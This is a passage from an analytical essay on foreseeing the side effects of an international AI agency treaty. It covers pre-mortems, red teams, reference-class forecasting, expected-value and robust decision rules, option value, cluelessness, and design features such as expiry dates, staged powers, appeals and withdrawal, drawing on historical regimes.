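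Risk-risk analysis is good at organising side effects and fairly good at estimating their size when data exist, but somebody has to think of them first.

### Pre-mortems

A pre-mortem is a meeting that a team holds before it carries out a plan. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes the steps. The leader tells the team that the plan has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down every reason they can think of for the failure, including ones they would normally be too polite to mention. They then take turns reading out one reason each until the lists run out, and the leader revises the plan. In one session, a man who had said nothing in a long kickoff meeting pointed out that the software would take hours to run on the laptops that soldiers used in the field.

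As Collins explains in *The premortem*, people in a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they considered that it might. Nobody assessed the quality of the reasons. Klein cites this experiment to support the method, but wrongly writes that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

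Additional reasons can still be useful if they are as good as the others. Rollier and Turner (1992), in *Creativity in Strategic Planning*, tested something close to this on 64 experienced business people. Each wrote one plan looking forward from a set of scenarios and another looking back on the scenarios as if they had already happened. They wrote an average of 15.0 planning statements when looking back and 13.5 when looking forward, an 11% gain. Two retired planners gave the statements about the same average score in both conditions, although their scores agreed only weakly.

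The best evidence on finding overlooked risks comes from a 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff, which Collins summarises. Teams drawn from 101 programme managers and engineers had 45 minutes to find the risks in fitting a new fuse to a torpedo. The scenario came from a real project whose planners had missed some serious problems. Teams that held a pre-mortem found more of those problems than teams that brainstormed, and more risks that judges considered both original and plausible. In an earlier study of 178 students, a pre-mortem on a plan for a flu lockdown reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons did.

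*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four studies with 2,345 participants. People who did a pre-mortem on their own predictions or goals became less confident, but they blamed the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck, and were no more likely to do anything about it. Diplomats who imagine the failure of their own treaty may similarly write "China cheated" several times and never "we set the threshold in the wrong place". Whoever leads the exercise could ask each person for at least three reasons for failure that the drafters control.

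Practitioners are more enthusiastic about pre-mortems. EFCOG, a group of contractors that run US Department of Energy sites, reviewed 39 pre-mortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site and strongly recommended the method, but it did not compare these projects with any that went without one.

Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have held pre-mortems inside the US government, warn that news of one may leak and weaken support for a strategy, and that opponents can use the exercise to water a plan down. They therefore held theirs quietly, in a trusted group, with no written record. This helps participants speak candidly, but nobody outside the group can check whether officials acted on what they heard. A reasonable compromise would be to keep a list of the problems raised and publish it, without naming who raised them, after the treaty is signed.

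Gandhi's studies included the opposite of a pre-mortem, the *preparade*, in which people imagine success and explain it. Rollier and Turner's planners also explained successes. A team assessing a treaty should do both exercises, because a pre-mortem alone will produce a list of harms and no unexpected benefits.

### Red teams

A *red team* is a group that attacks a plan as an opponent would. In 2015, news leaked that undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Tests like this show how much of the promised benefit exists, which a list of costs can't do.

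Unlike the testers, a red team reviewing arguments about a treaty has no clear measure of success, so if it wants to find faults, it may invent some. In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outside hawks, known as Team B, write a rival assessment of Soviet strategy. The panel expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was about 235.

Critics with a stake in the outcome are still useful because they know where to look. A red team for an AI treaty might include a lawyer who has defended a chip smuggler, an engineer from a laboratory just above the treaty's threshold, a civil-liberties group and an official from a country that expects to stay outside. A neutral panel should pay them only for faults it can trace step by step, as software companies pay hackers for bugs they can reproduce. It should pay the same for an unlisted benefit.

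### Comparison with similar institutions

Kahneman's curriculum team would have made a better forecast if it had asked how long similar teams had taken. *Reference class forecasting* turns this into a procedure. The analyst chooses a class of past cases, collects their results, starts the forecast from the typical result, and adjusts it only where good evidence shows that the new case differs. British government departments have had to raise their early cost estimates on this basis since 2003.

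The method was designed to estimate costs that are already in the budget. To find unlisted costs, the analyst has to read the histories of the institutions in the class and note what surprised their founders. Four international bodies have inspected states for weapons of mass destruction: the IAEA, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and two successive UN commissions in Iraq. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the first Iraq commission as cover for eavesdropping. In 2002, the members of the chemical weapons body voted out its head, José Bustani, after an American campaign against him, and an international tribunal later ruled his dismissal unlawful.

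A powerful member interfered with at least two of the four, and none of the four grew into a power that governments couldn't control. Four cases is a very small sample, and all dealt with weapons that most governments said they didn't want. But they suggest that designers of an AI agency should worry at least as much about one member dominating the agency as about the agency dominating its members.

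The forecast depends heavily on the choice of reference class. Someone who compares an AI agency with Gray's economic organisations would expect a 38% chance that it becomes a zombie, while someone who compares it with the American federal government would think it likely to expand. An analyst should use several classes, and say which one they chose first and why.

### Maps of consequences and official checklists

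In 1971 the futurist Jerome Glenn devised the *futures wheel*. A group writes a change in the middle of a page, draws its direct consequences around it, then draws the consequences of each of those. This helps the group find harms several steps away from a rule, such as the higher inhaler prices that followed the Montreal Protocol. If each entry leads to five more, five steps produce 3,905 consequences. That is too many to study, so the group will prune the map, probably by removing whatever sounds unlikely.

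Scenarios help a group decide which entries to keep on its list. The group describes a few different futures, such as one in which AI training becomes cheap and one in which it doesn't, and maps the rule's effects in each. It keeps the entries that matter in several futures. Robust decision making uses a computer to do this across thousands of futures. The usual evidence for scenarios is Pierre Wack's claim that they helped the oil company Shell recognise the coming 1973 oil crisis sooner than its rivals, though Wack had worked on those scenarios himself.

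Official guidance mostly takes the form of checklists. The European Commission's *Better Regulation Toolbox* (2023) lists many possible economic, social and environmental effects, including those on fundamental rights and developing countries, and has a chapter on foresight. In its best-practice principles for regulatory impact assessment (2020), the OECD tells governments to start early, compare several options including doing nothing, and consult the people affected. Its *Strategic Foresight Toolkit* (2025) lists 25 possible disruptions for officials to test a policy against.

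A checklist helps prevent omissions, but it rarely reveals effects that nobody has seen before, because its entries come from past laws. Officials also skip checklists when they're in a hurry. In November 2025 the European Ombudsman criticised the Commission for taking procedural shortcuts on several proposals that it had treated as urgent. An AI treaty after an accident would be more urgent than any of them, and UN negotiators don't have to assess a treaty's impact.

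### Asking the people who would pay

Consultation should start from the map because it shows who might lose. Officials should then ask each group what it would do differently under the rule, which is more informative than asking whether it likes the rule. A hospital in Lagos might reply that it would switch from an American model to whatever model it could download.

An open invitation to comment won't reach every group that a rule affects. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) studied more than 30 American rules and almost 1,700 comments, and found that agencies appeared to change their final rules to suit business commenters but not others. To hear from the other groups, officials would have to seek them out and pay for their time.

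People who will lose a future benefit also need someone to speak for them, as a cancer doctor could for patients who will need morphine. People who are consulted may exaggerate, and the falsified survey of child mortality in Iraq is an extreme example. The best protection is to ask them to explain how the effect they claim would come about, in a way that someone else can check.

### An international AI agency, function by function

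The institution to assess is the one Stubb and Støre asked states to explore in September 2026. It would set standards, verify compliance, and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold, but it would have no penalties of its own. For each function, an assessor can ask who would gain and lose power and access, what people would do differently, what would happen if a member captured the agency or everyone ignored it, and what unplanned good it might do.

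Standards give power to the people who write the tests and to laboratories that can lend them staff. Small developers lose some access to customers if buyers start to demand a certificate. Developers will also train their models to pass the tests, so scores may rise faster than safety does.

Regulatory capture would do damage that is hard to notice. A weak standard could be worse than none if courts and insurers treated a certificate as proof that a company had been careful. If everyone ignored the standard, it would do little harm beyond wasting some salaries.

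Shared testing of AI models could bring considerable unplanned benefits. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 governments each test the same six new models a year at $1 million a test. They spend $120 million in total, while testing each model once and sharing the results would cost $6 million. Small countries that could never have tested a model themselves would get the results too. Having three or four teams test each model would keep most of the saving without relying on a single team's judgement.

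Inspectors verifying compliance would learn where the chips are and what runs on them. The history of the UN weapons commission in Iraq suggests that a member state's intelligence service would try to learn it too. Universities and companies could lose access to rented chips if cloud providers decided that checking small customers wasn't worth the trouble, as banks did with money-transfer firms.

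Verification also poses the airport problem, because some users will switch to models that nobody checks. Suppose it makes the covered models 30% less risky while 5% of users leave for unchecked ones. If total risk was 1 before, it is now 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × *k*, where *k* is how many times riskier an unchecked model is than the covered models were at the start. Total risk falls as long as *k* is below 6.7. If 10% of users leave, *k* has to be below 3.7. This treats risk as proportional to the number of users, which suits fraud much better than an engineered pandemic. Even so, designers need to know both *k* and the share of users who would leave, and nobody has measured either.

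An agency captured by one side might inspect only that side's rivals. An ignored agency might be worse, because a report that found no violations could reassure governments even though it covered only declared sites, as happened with Iraq in the 1980s.

Verification could also reduce fear of rivals. In 1961, American satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles, far fewer than American politicians had feared. A credible report that a rival has no secret training run could likewise remove a reason to race. And a company that has to account for every chip may notice sooner that somebody is stealing its model.

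The nearest precedent for a convening power is the World Health Organization, whose director-general can call an expert committee and declare an international emergency. The WHO declared one for Covid-19 on 30 January 2020, but governments could ignore it without penalty, and many took few precautions until March.

Strong international governance can also penalize developers for reporting dangers honestly. South African scientists reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, and dozens of countries restricted travel from southern Africa within days. If an AI laboratory expects similar restrictions after reporting a dangerous capability, it has a reason not to test for one. The agency could reduce this problem by promising not to restrict a developer solely because of a prompt report, though its members would have to keep that promise.

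Whoever decides that a model has crossed a capability threshold gains power, because the announcement affects share prices and military deployments. Governments excluded from the decision lose the chance to influence what happens next. Competitors may also learn from the announcement that the capability is possible, which is often the most useful thing for them to know.

The unplanned benefit would probably come between AI emergencies. Officials who have met and have a working telephone number for each other can use it in a crisis unrelated to AI, much as the Bank for International Settlements was put to other uses after reparations ended.

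Several of these entries would change the design. The agency should inspect fewer sites than it could, keep its chip data in more than one place, and protect honest reporters. A desk exercise like this one relies on published history and guesswork, so officials would still need to check it with a red team and with the hospital in Lagos.

### Would the questions have worked in the past?

The economist Robert Hahn forecast the airport harm years before it happened. After TWA flight 800 crashed in 1996 and President Clinton tightened airport security, Hahn's *The Cost of Antiterrorist Rhetoric* estimated that the new measures would cause about 60 extra road deaths a year, with a range of 30 to 140. He took existing estimates of how many travellers stop flying when it gets more expensive, and adjusted for the fact that they would mostly drive on rural interstates, which are safer than average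 roads. The Federal Aviation Administration had made a similar argument a year earlier, when it found that requiring child seats on planes might kill more infants than it saved because some families would drive. The measures Hahn studied were milder than those of 2001, so his estimate isn't strictly comparable with Blalock and colleagues', but the two are of similar size.

Hahn was much less successful at estimating benefits. He counted 548 deaths from sabotage of American airliners since 1982, about 37 a year, and concluded that the measures would probably cause more deaths than they prevented, even if they ended sabotage. He did say that he couldn't rule out a dramatic increase. Five years later the 9/11 attacks killed almost 3,000 people, as many as his rate predicted for about 80 years. Screening checked bags for bombs wouldn't have stopped hijackers with knives in the cabin, so his conclusion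 about that measure may still be right, but his estimate of the yearly deaths was too low.

The table applies the same test to the other regimes, using only what people could have known when they designed each one.

| What appeared later | Question that raises it | What the designers could have known | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients without morphine (1961 convention) | Who loses access? | The need, which their own preamble mentions | Found, then neglected |
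| Opium growing moves to new countries | What do people do differently? | China's suppression had already moved production | Findable |
| India's 1974 test with plutonium from a civilian reactor | What do people do differently? | An American report in 1946 warned that civilian and military work overlap | Found, then accepted |
| Dearer inhalers (1987 protocol) | Who loses access? | That inhalers used CFCs, but not the later patents | Half found |
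| Slower global warming (1987 protocol) | What unplanned good might it do? | Scientists had known since 1975 that CFCs trap heat | Findable |
| Banks drop whole groups of customers (1989 standards) | Who loses access? | Little, as billion-dollar fines on banks came much later | Probably missed |
| Governments harass charities (2001 recommendation) | What if somebody captures it? | Many governments were already hostile to charities | Findable |

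Six of the seven look at least partly findable, but the test favors that result, because anyone who knows about the inhalers can think of a question that leads to them. The test also ignores false alarms. In 1989, for example, the US transportation secretary told Congress that matching every bag to a passenger on domestic flights "would probably paralyze" the system of hub airports. Airlines had to match or screen all bags from January 2002, and the hubs kept working, though this is a loose test of his warning because airlines could screen bags instead of matching them. If the questions produced 50 warnings about each regime and four came true, a designer who acted on all of them would never build anything.

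A fair test would give analysts the founding documents of regimes they don't recognise, with names and dates disguised. Half the analysts would use the questions and the other half would only discuss the plan. Judges would then score both groups on the harms and benefits that followed, and count the warnings that did not come true. The torpedo experiment did this on a small scale, but nobody seems to have tried it with a treaty.

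Even a perfect score wouldn't have helped the patients without morphine, because the drafters already knew their needs. An official report warned about reactors in 1946, and Hahn published his forecast five years before Congress ordered the screening of every bag. In all three cases the problem was known in time, but the people who designed the rules weren't required to quantify it or explain why they were going ahead anyway.

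## Weighing costs and benefits when probabilities are unknown

Officials who go ahead despite a known cost need some rule for comparing it with the benefits. In the simplest rule, a regime is worth having if

d > m·b + c

In this rule, d is how much the regime lowers the chance of catastrophe, and m is how much it raises the chance of lasting misrule. b is how bad misrule would be compared with the catastrophe, so 0.5 means half as bad. c is the regime's other costs, as a share of the value the future would otherwise have.

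The rule comes from comparing expected values. Suppose a future that goes well is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth 0, and catastrophe and misrule never happen together. If their chances without the regime are p and q, the future is worth 1 − p − q·b on average. With the regime, it is worth about 1 − (p − d) − (q + m)·b − c. The regime therefore adds about d − m·b − c, where d is the fall in the chance of catastrophe and m is the rise in the chance of misrule. For an agency that stopped a company from seizing power, m would be negative.

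The table works the rule with three sets of invented numbers.

| | Counting all future people | Counting only people alive now | Agency that is easy to capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| m | 1% | 1% | 1.5% |
| b | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| c | 0.001% | 8% | 0.1% |
| m·b + c | 0.5% | 8.5% | 0.85% |
| Worth having? | Yes | No | Barely |

The first two columns describe the same treaty, which delays advanced AI by ten years. That is 0.001% of a million-year future, but about 8% of the people now alive would die during the delay and miss the much longer lives that Bostrom hopes superintelligence could bring. The answer depends on c, which differs by a factor of 8,000 depending on whose lives count, and experiments on AI can't settle whose lives should count.

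In the third column, the result depends on b, the badness of permanent tyranny relative to extinction. The regime fails if b is above 0.6, as it would be for anyone who thinks permanent tyranny is nearly as bad as extinction. For a sceptic about AI risk, the result depends on d, the amount by which the regime reduces the chance of catastrophe. A regime can't remove more risk than exists, so if the chance of catastrophe without it is 0.1%, it fails in all three columns.

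The rule also gives little weight to some terrible harms. If enforcing a treaty killed 500,000 people a year for ten years, that would add only about 0.06% to c, even if we count only people alive now. Someone who thinks governments must not sacrifice bystanders to lower a risk slightly would reject the rule whatever the numbers.

### Why people disagree about the inputs

There are no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate d. Tabarrok points out in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* that statistics can't show whether Bostrom's urn contains a black ball until somebody draws one or the urn is empty. He claims that a global government would probably raise existential risk overall, which would mean that m·b is larger than d.

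Developers' reactions can also shrink d. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* suggests that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, and that selfish developers would rationally accept more. Suppose a developer will release a model only if the risk is below 20%. If safety research cuts the risk from 30% to 15%, the developer releases the model, and the actual danger rises from zero to 15%. A treaty that improved safety methods without controlling releases could have the same effect.

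The dispute over c is partly moral, since Bostrom's case for accepting high risks counts only existing people. In a note introducing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that he left out the impersonal view, which aims to minimise existential risk, and that a full judgement would have to include it. But people who care about the same lives can disagree. The Swedish statistician Olle Häggström is 58, so a long delay might deprive him of a longer life. Yet in *Full speed ahead*, he calls the case for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances, and he worries about being killed by AI before he turns 65.

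### Looking for the futures in which a policy fails

Researchers at RAND developed *robust decision making* for disputes like these. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) define *deep uncertainty* as a situation in which analysts don't know, or the parties can't agree on, how the world works, how likely things are, or how to value the outcomes, and an AI treaty involves all three problems.

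Ordinary decision analysis collects probabilities and finds the policy with the best average result. Robust decision making starts from a policy and uses a computer to search for futures in which it does badly. Analysts measure how badly it does by its *regret*, the difference between the policy's result in a given future and the best result any available policy would get in that future.

Their test case was economic growth and pollution in the 21st century. They first tried 16 fixed policies for cutting pollution per unit of output, from doing nothing to a crash programme, and each failed badly in some futures. Mild policies did too little where the economy grew faster than clean technology, and drastic ones were wasteful where the problem would mostly have gone away without them.

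The next policy tested was a binding target that did not allow pollution intensity to rise. In the scenario where it performed worst, cutting pollution cost poorer countries about ten times as much as it had in the past, and the target wrecked their economies.

The most promising policy kept the target but relaxed it whenever the yearly cost exceeded 1% of output. It did badly in only 51 of 2,278 futures. Lempert and colleagues calculated how likely those 51 would have to be for another policy to become the better choice, without estimating how likely they actually were. Each would have to be nearly ten times as likely as each of the other futures, which would give the 51 a combined probability of about 19%. When the team allowed for sudden advances in technology, the factor fell to five and the combined probability to about 12%.

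This exercise replaces dozens of disputed probabilities with one question, whether the bad futures are more than about 19% likely. Lempert and colleagues present it as a demonstration, and their model was too simple for policy advice. The threshold for an AI treaty would probably be much lower because some of the bad futures would be permanent.

The next table applies a simplified version to AI. Each cell gives an invented loss, as a percentage of the future's value, with the regret in brackets.

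| | Dangerous AI, honest agency | Dangerous AI, captured agency | Safe AI, honest agency | Safe AI, captured agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 20 (15) | 20 (7) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Halt | 5 (0) | 15 (2) | 4 (4) | 14 (14) |
| Inspection, with limits only if tests find danger | 8 (3) | 13 (0) | 1 (1) | 6 (6) |

Inspection is the best policy in only one of the four futures, but its largest regret is 6, compared with 14 for a halt and 15 for no treaty. Adding a fifth future, in which dangerous training becomes so cheap that inspectors miss it, could change this ranking. If inspection loses 21 in that future and a halt that also covers research loses 5, inspection's largest regret rises to 16 and the halt does best on this measure. The method depends on someone thinking of the fifth future and on people agreeing that it is plausible enough to include.

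The same search can include disagreements about values. Lempert and colleagues scored each policy on four measures of human welfare, which gave different weights to poorer countries and the environment, and looked for a policy that did well on all four. An assessor of an AI treaty could likewise calculate c with and without counting future generations.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied whether to develop a natural area that nobody can restore afterwards. Waiting has extra value if people will learn more in the meantime, because they can still develop the area later but can't undo the development. Economists call this *quasi-option value*, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only when there is uncertainty, the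 decision is irreversible, and people have a chance to learn more.

Suppose that releasing a powerful AI now is equally likely to produce a benefit of 100 units or a harm of 80, and that nobody can undo the release. The expected gain is 10, so someone who had to decide today would release it. Now suppose that waiting a year would reveal which case is true but reduce the benefit from 100 to 85. They would then release it only in the good case, for an expected gain of 42.5. Waiting without learning anything would have an expected gain of only 2.5, so the information is worth 40.

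The same calculation can also count against a permanent agency. Suppose the agency has an even chance of producing 100 units of benefit or, if someone captures it, 80 units of harm, and that a year's delay reduces its benefits by 15 units. Waiting again looks better. Critics and advocates can both be right that the other side's plan is irreversible, so an analysis that applies option value to only one plan will favor the other.

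The conflict disappears once waiting carries a risk. Suppose an AI accident would cause a loss of 1,000 units and the agency would prevent it. Delaying the agency for a year is a mistake if the accident has more than a 3.25% chance of happening in that year, because the expected loss would exceed the 32.5 units gained by waiting.

A temporary regime might keep both choices open. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, distinguishes waiting from running a pilot, in which a company pays a limited cost to learn how the technology works in its own organisation. Governments won't learn how inspection works by waiting either, but they would learn much more from a three-year inspectorate covering five companies. According to the study, however, a later decision is a real option only if there is a credible right to make it, a limit on the possible loss, and a meaningful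 choice when the time comes. A "temporary" agency that can never be closed does not meet these conditions.

Stopping a technology can also stop people from learning whether it is dangerous. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models two ways of finding out, which are using more of the technology and waiting. Using more is risky because it can't be undone, while waiting delays the benefits. The model favours speed limits that change as evidence arrives. The paper judges the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments premature in hindsight, because stronger models had done no significant harm and had taught people a great deal. However, the paper appeared in June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, and a few years without significant harm are weak evidence about rare disasters.

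### When the long-run effects may defeat any estimate

The philosopher Hilary Greaves raises a deeper problem in *Cluelessness* (2016), which is that any act has effects that spread for centuries, and most of them are unforeseeable. A motorcade at a treaty signing will delay thousands of drivers, change which children they conceive, and so change everything those children do. Greaves thinks this kind of ignorance, which she calls *simple cluelessness*, is harmless. For every story in which the motorcade leads to a future dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which its absence does, so the two cancel out when we calculate expected value.

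*Complex cluelessness* is harder to dismiss. It arises when there are some reasons to think one option will have much better long-run effects, some reasons to think the other will, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's main example is charity. Bed nets save children from malaria, but they also change the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. She adds that any large government decision, such as whether to go to war, raises the same problem. Strong AI governance fits this description well, since it might prevent extinction or entrench a tyranny, and the arguments for each are quite different in kind.

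Greaves explores an account on which a rational person in this position should keep a set of probabilities rather than settle on one. Suppose d is 1%, b is 0.5, c is negligible, and a person's range for m runs from 0.1% to 10%. Then m·b lies between 0.05% and 5%, so the treaty is worth having at one end of the range and harmful at the other. One principle would permit either choice, and another would permit neither. Greaves thinks the most promising principle makes it indeterminate whether signing is permissible, which doesn't help a foreign minister decide.

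There are several replies:

- The minister can simply settle on a best guess for m, as orthodox decision theory recommends. The guess may be arbitrary, but the rule then gives an answer.
- Greaves herself doubts how deep the problem goes, because choosing a job or a degree has the same structure and most people cope.
- Not signing has unknown long-run effects too, so cluelessness gives no support to critics or to advocates.
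- People can be clueless about whether to have a treaty and still compare two versions of it. Almost nobody's probabilities favour an agency that leaks its chip data over an otherwise identical one that doesn't.

The last reply is the most useful because it leaves practical work to do even if the big question has no answer. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019), however, argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes. If so, the problem undermines every decision that depends on consequences, including those about AI treaties.

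### Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005), in *Shaping the Future*, recommend policies with built-in ways to adapt as circumstances change, such as the cost limit in their pollution study. The usual mechanism in law is an expiry date, but governments often renew expiring laws and powers routinely. Under an American law of 1976, a president's emergency powers lapse after a year unless the president renews them. President Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, when Iranians were holding American diplomats hostage. The hostages came home in January 1981, but presidents were still renewing the emergency in 2025. Britain's Parliament passed a temporary terrorism law in 1974, renewed or re-enacted it for a quarter of a century, and then replaced it with a permanent one.

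Expiry dates sometimes force a real decision. After the 9/11 attacks Congress gave American investigators new surveillance powers, 16 of which were due to expire. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. But in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden exposed the bulk collection of telephone records, the power behind the programme came up for renewal and Congress ended bulk collection. Because the power would have lapsed if Congress did nothing, its supporters had to compromise with opponents.

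The Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. Countries without nuclear weapons used the deadline to win promises, including a ban on nuclear tests and work towards a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Governments signed the test ban in 1996, but it has never taken effect, and the Middle East zone does not exist. Because those countries had agreed to make the treaty permanent, they could no longer use the threat of expiry as leverage.

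An expiry date also weakens a regime, because a government that dislikes the rules can wait for them to expire. President Trump cited the expiry dates in the Iran nuclear agreement as one reason for leaving it in 2018. New START, which capped American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 with no treaty to replace it.

The end of an AI pause could be dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that pauses while computing power keeps growing. Waiting at a dangerous level of capability adds risk, but the laboratory then passes through the later dangerous levels faster. In one example, the pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even though researchers learn nothing from it. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk instead. The faster progress after a pause could also add risk if risk rises more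 than proportionally with speed. The paper cites a warning from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that computing power left unused under an international agreement could produce a very fast takeoff once the agreement ends. Drafters could reduce this danger by having the limits lifted in steps.

Scheduled reviews are milder, because the regime continues unless somebody acts. The American emergencies law also tells Congress to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, yet neither house voted on ending one until 2019. Reviews under the Montreal Protocol have worked much better. Its members must reassess the controls at least every four years, using reports from expert panels on science, environmental effects, and technology and economics. Unlike a vague duty to "keep costs under review", this process gives the panels a deadline and has them report to a meeting that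 can change the rules. The drawback is that regular reviews give opponents repeated chances to weaken the treaty and leave companies unsure which rules will apply when an investment pays off.

### Narrow mandates and staged powers

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons shows the drawback of a narrow mandate. Its fact-finding mission in Syria could determine whether someone had used chemical weapons but not who. A separate joint investigation with the UN could name the culprits, until Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. In June 2018 the organisation's members voted by 82 to 24 to let it assign blame itself. They had a good reason, but the vote also showed that whether a mandate stays narrow depends on the rule for changing it.

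A mandate can also be too narrow to allow unplanned benefits. The organisation that prepares to enforce the nuclear test ban runs a worldwide network of seismic stations, which recorded the Indian Ocean earthquake of December 2004. The organisation had no arrangement for passing its data to tsunami warning centres until after the disaster. An AI agency that could use its chip register only to find illegal training might have to ignore evidence of a cyber attack. Drafters could allow exceptions for immediate danger to life, though officials would then decide what counts as immediate.

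Staged powers start small and grow only if evidence justifies expanding them. The Montreal Protocol first required rich countries to halve their production of the main CFCs by the end of the twentieth century. As the evidence of damage grew, governments agreed to phase them out completely, first setting a deadline of 2000 and then moving it up to 1996. Members can tighten the limits on a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote that binds everyone, but adding a new chemical requires each government's consent. As a result, the treaty could be tightened faster than it could be extended to new chemicals.

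Staged limits can be loosened as well as tightened. The American guidelines on recombinant DNA research were strict when they were introduced in 1976, and officials relaxed them from 1978 as experience showed that most of the experiments were safe. It should be possible to relax an AI limit in the same way. Negotiators could specify in the treaty which test results would loosen the limit, so that officials wouldn't be blamed for relaxing it on their own initiative.

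Staging slows the initial response. Scientists could measure the ozone layer thinning over years, but a dangerous AI model might appear without such warning. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) therefore recommends that governments build the capacity to act early and scale up quickly before they know whether they will need it. Critics fear that once this capacity exists, somebody will use it even if it isn't needed.

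### Appeal and withdrawal

From 2001 the UN Security Council froze the assets of many people it linked to al-Qaeda, who had no independent body to appeal to. Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, was put on the list that October. In 2008 the European Court of Justice struck down the EU's order against him because he hadn't been able to see or answer the evidence. The following year the Security Council created an ombudsperson's office to review requests for removal from the list. Since 2011 the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove someone has taken effect unless every member of the sanctions committee disagrees or one of them refers the case to the full Council. Kadi was removed in 2012, after 11 years on the list. Most of the cases the office has completed have ended in removal.

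The record suggests that the original list contained many mistakes, or at least many people whom governments couldn't justify keeping on it. The reform also required a court outside the UN. The office covers only that one list, so people under most other UN sanctions still have no comparable review. Allowing appeals would reduce an AI agency's secrecy, because governments would have to share intelligence with the reviewer, and would delay enforcement if a laboratory could keep training until the case ended. The agency could avoid most of that delay by freezing training first and hearing the appeal within weeks.

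A powerful member can also disable an appeal system. The United States blocked the appointment of judges to the World Trade Organization's appeal body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. A government that loses a dispute can now appeal to a body with no judges and keep the ruling from taking effect. The drafters of an AI treaty could let judges serve until their successors are appointed.

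The right to withdraw puts some pressure on an institution to reform. The United States left Unesco, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, at the end of 1984, complaining about its politics and management, and Britain followed a year later. Unesco cut its staff and changed its management, and both countries came back, Britain in 1997 and the United States in 2003. But the United States had paid a quarter of the budget. A threat to leave from Kenya would have put much less pressure on the agency, so the right to withdraw mainly protects large members from hidden costs.

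A state can also take a treaty's benefits and then withdraw. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993 and suspended the withdrawal one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it said it needed to give only one more day's notice, and left. An AI treaty could require a departing state to keep accepting inspection of any chips it had obtained as a member. This wouldn't work for trained models, because inspectors could never be sure they had found every copy.
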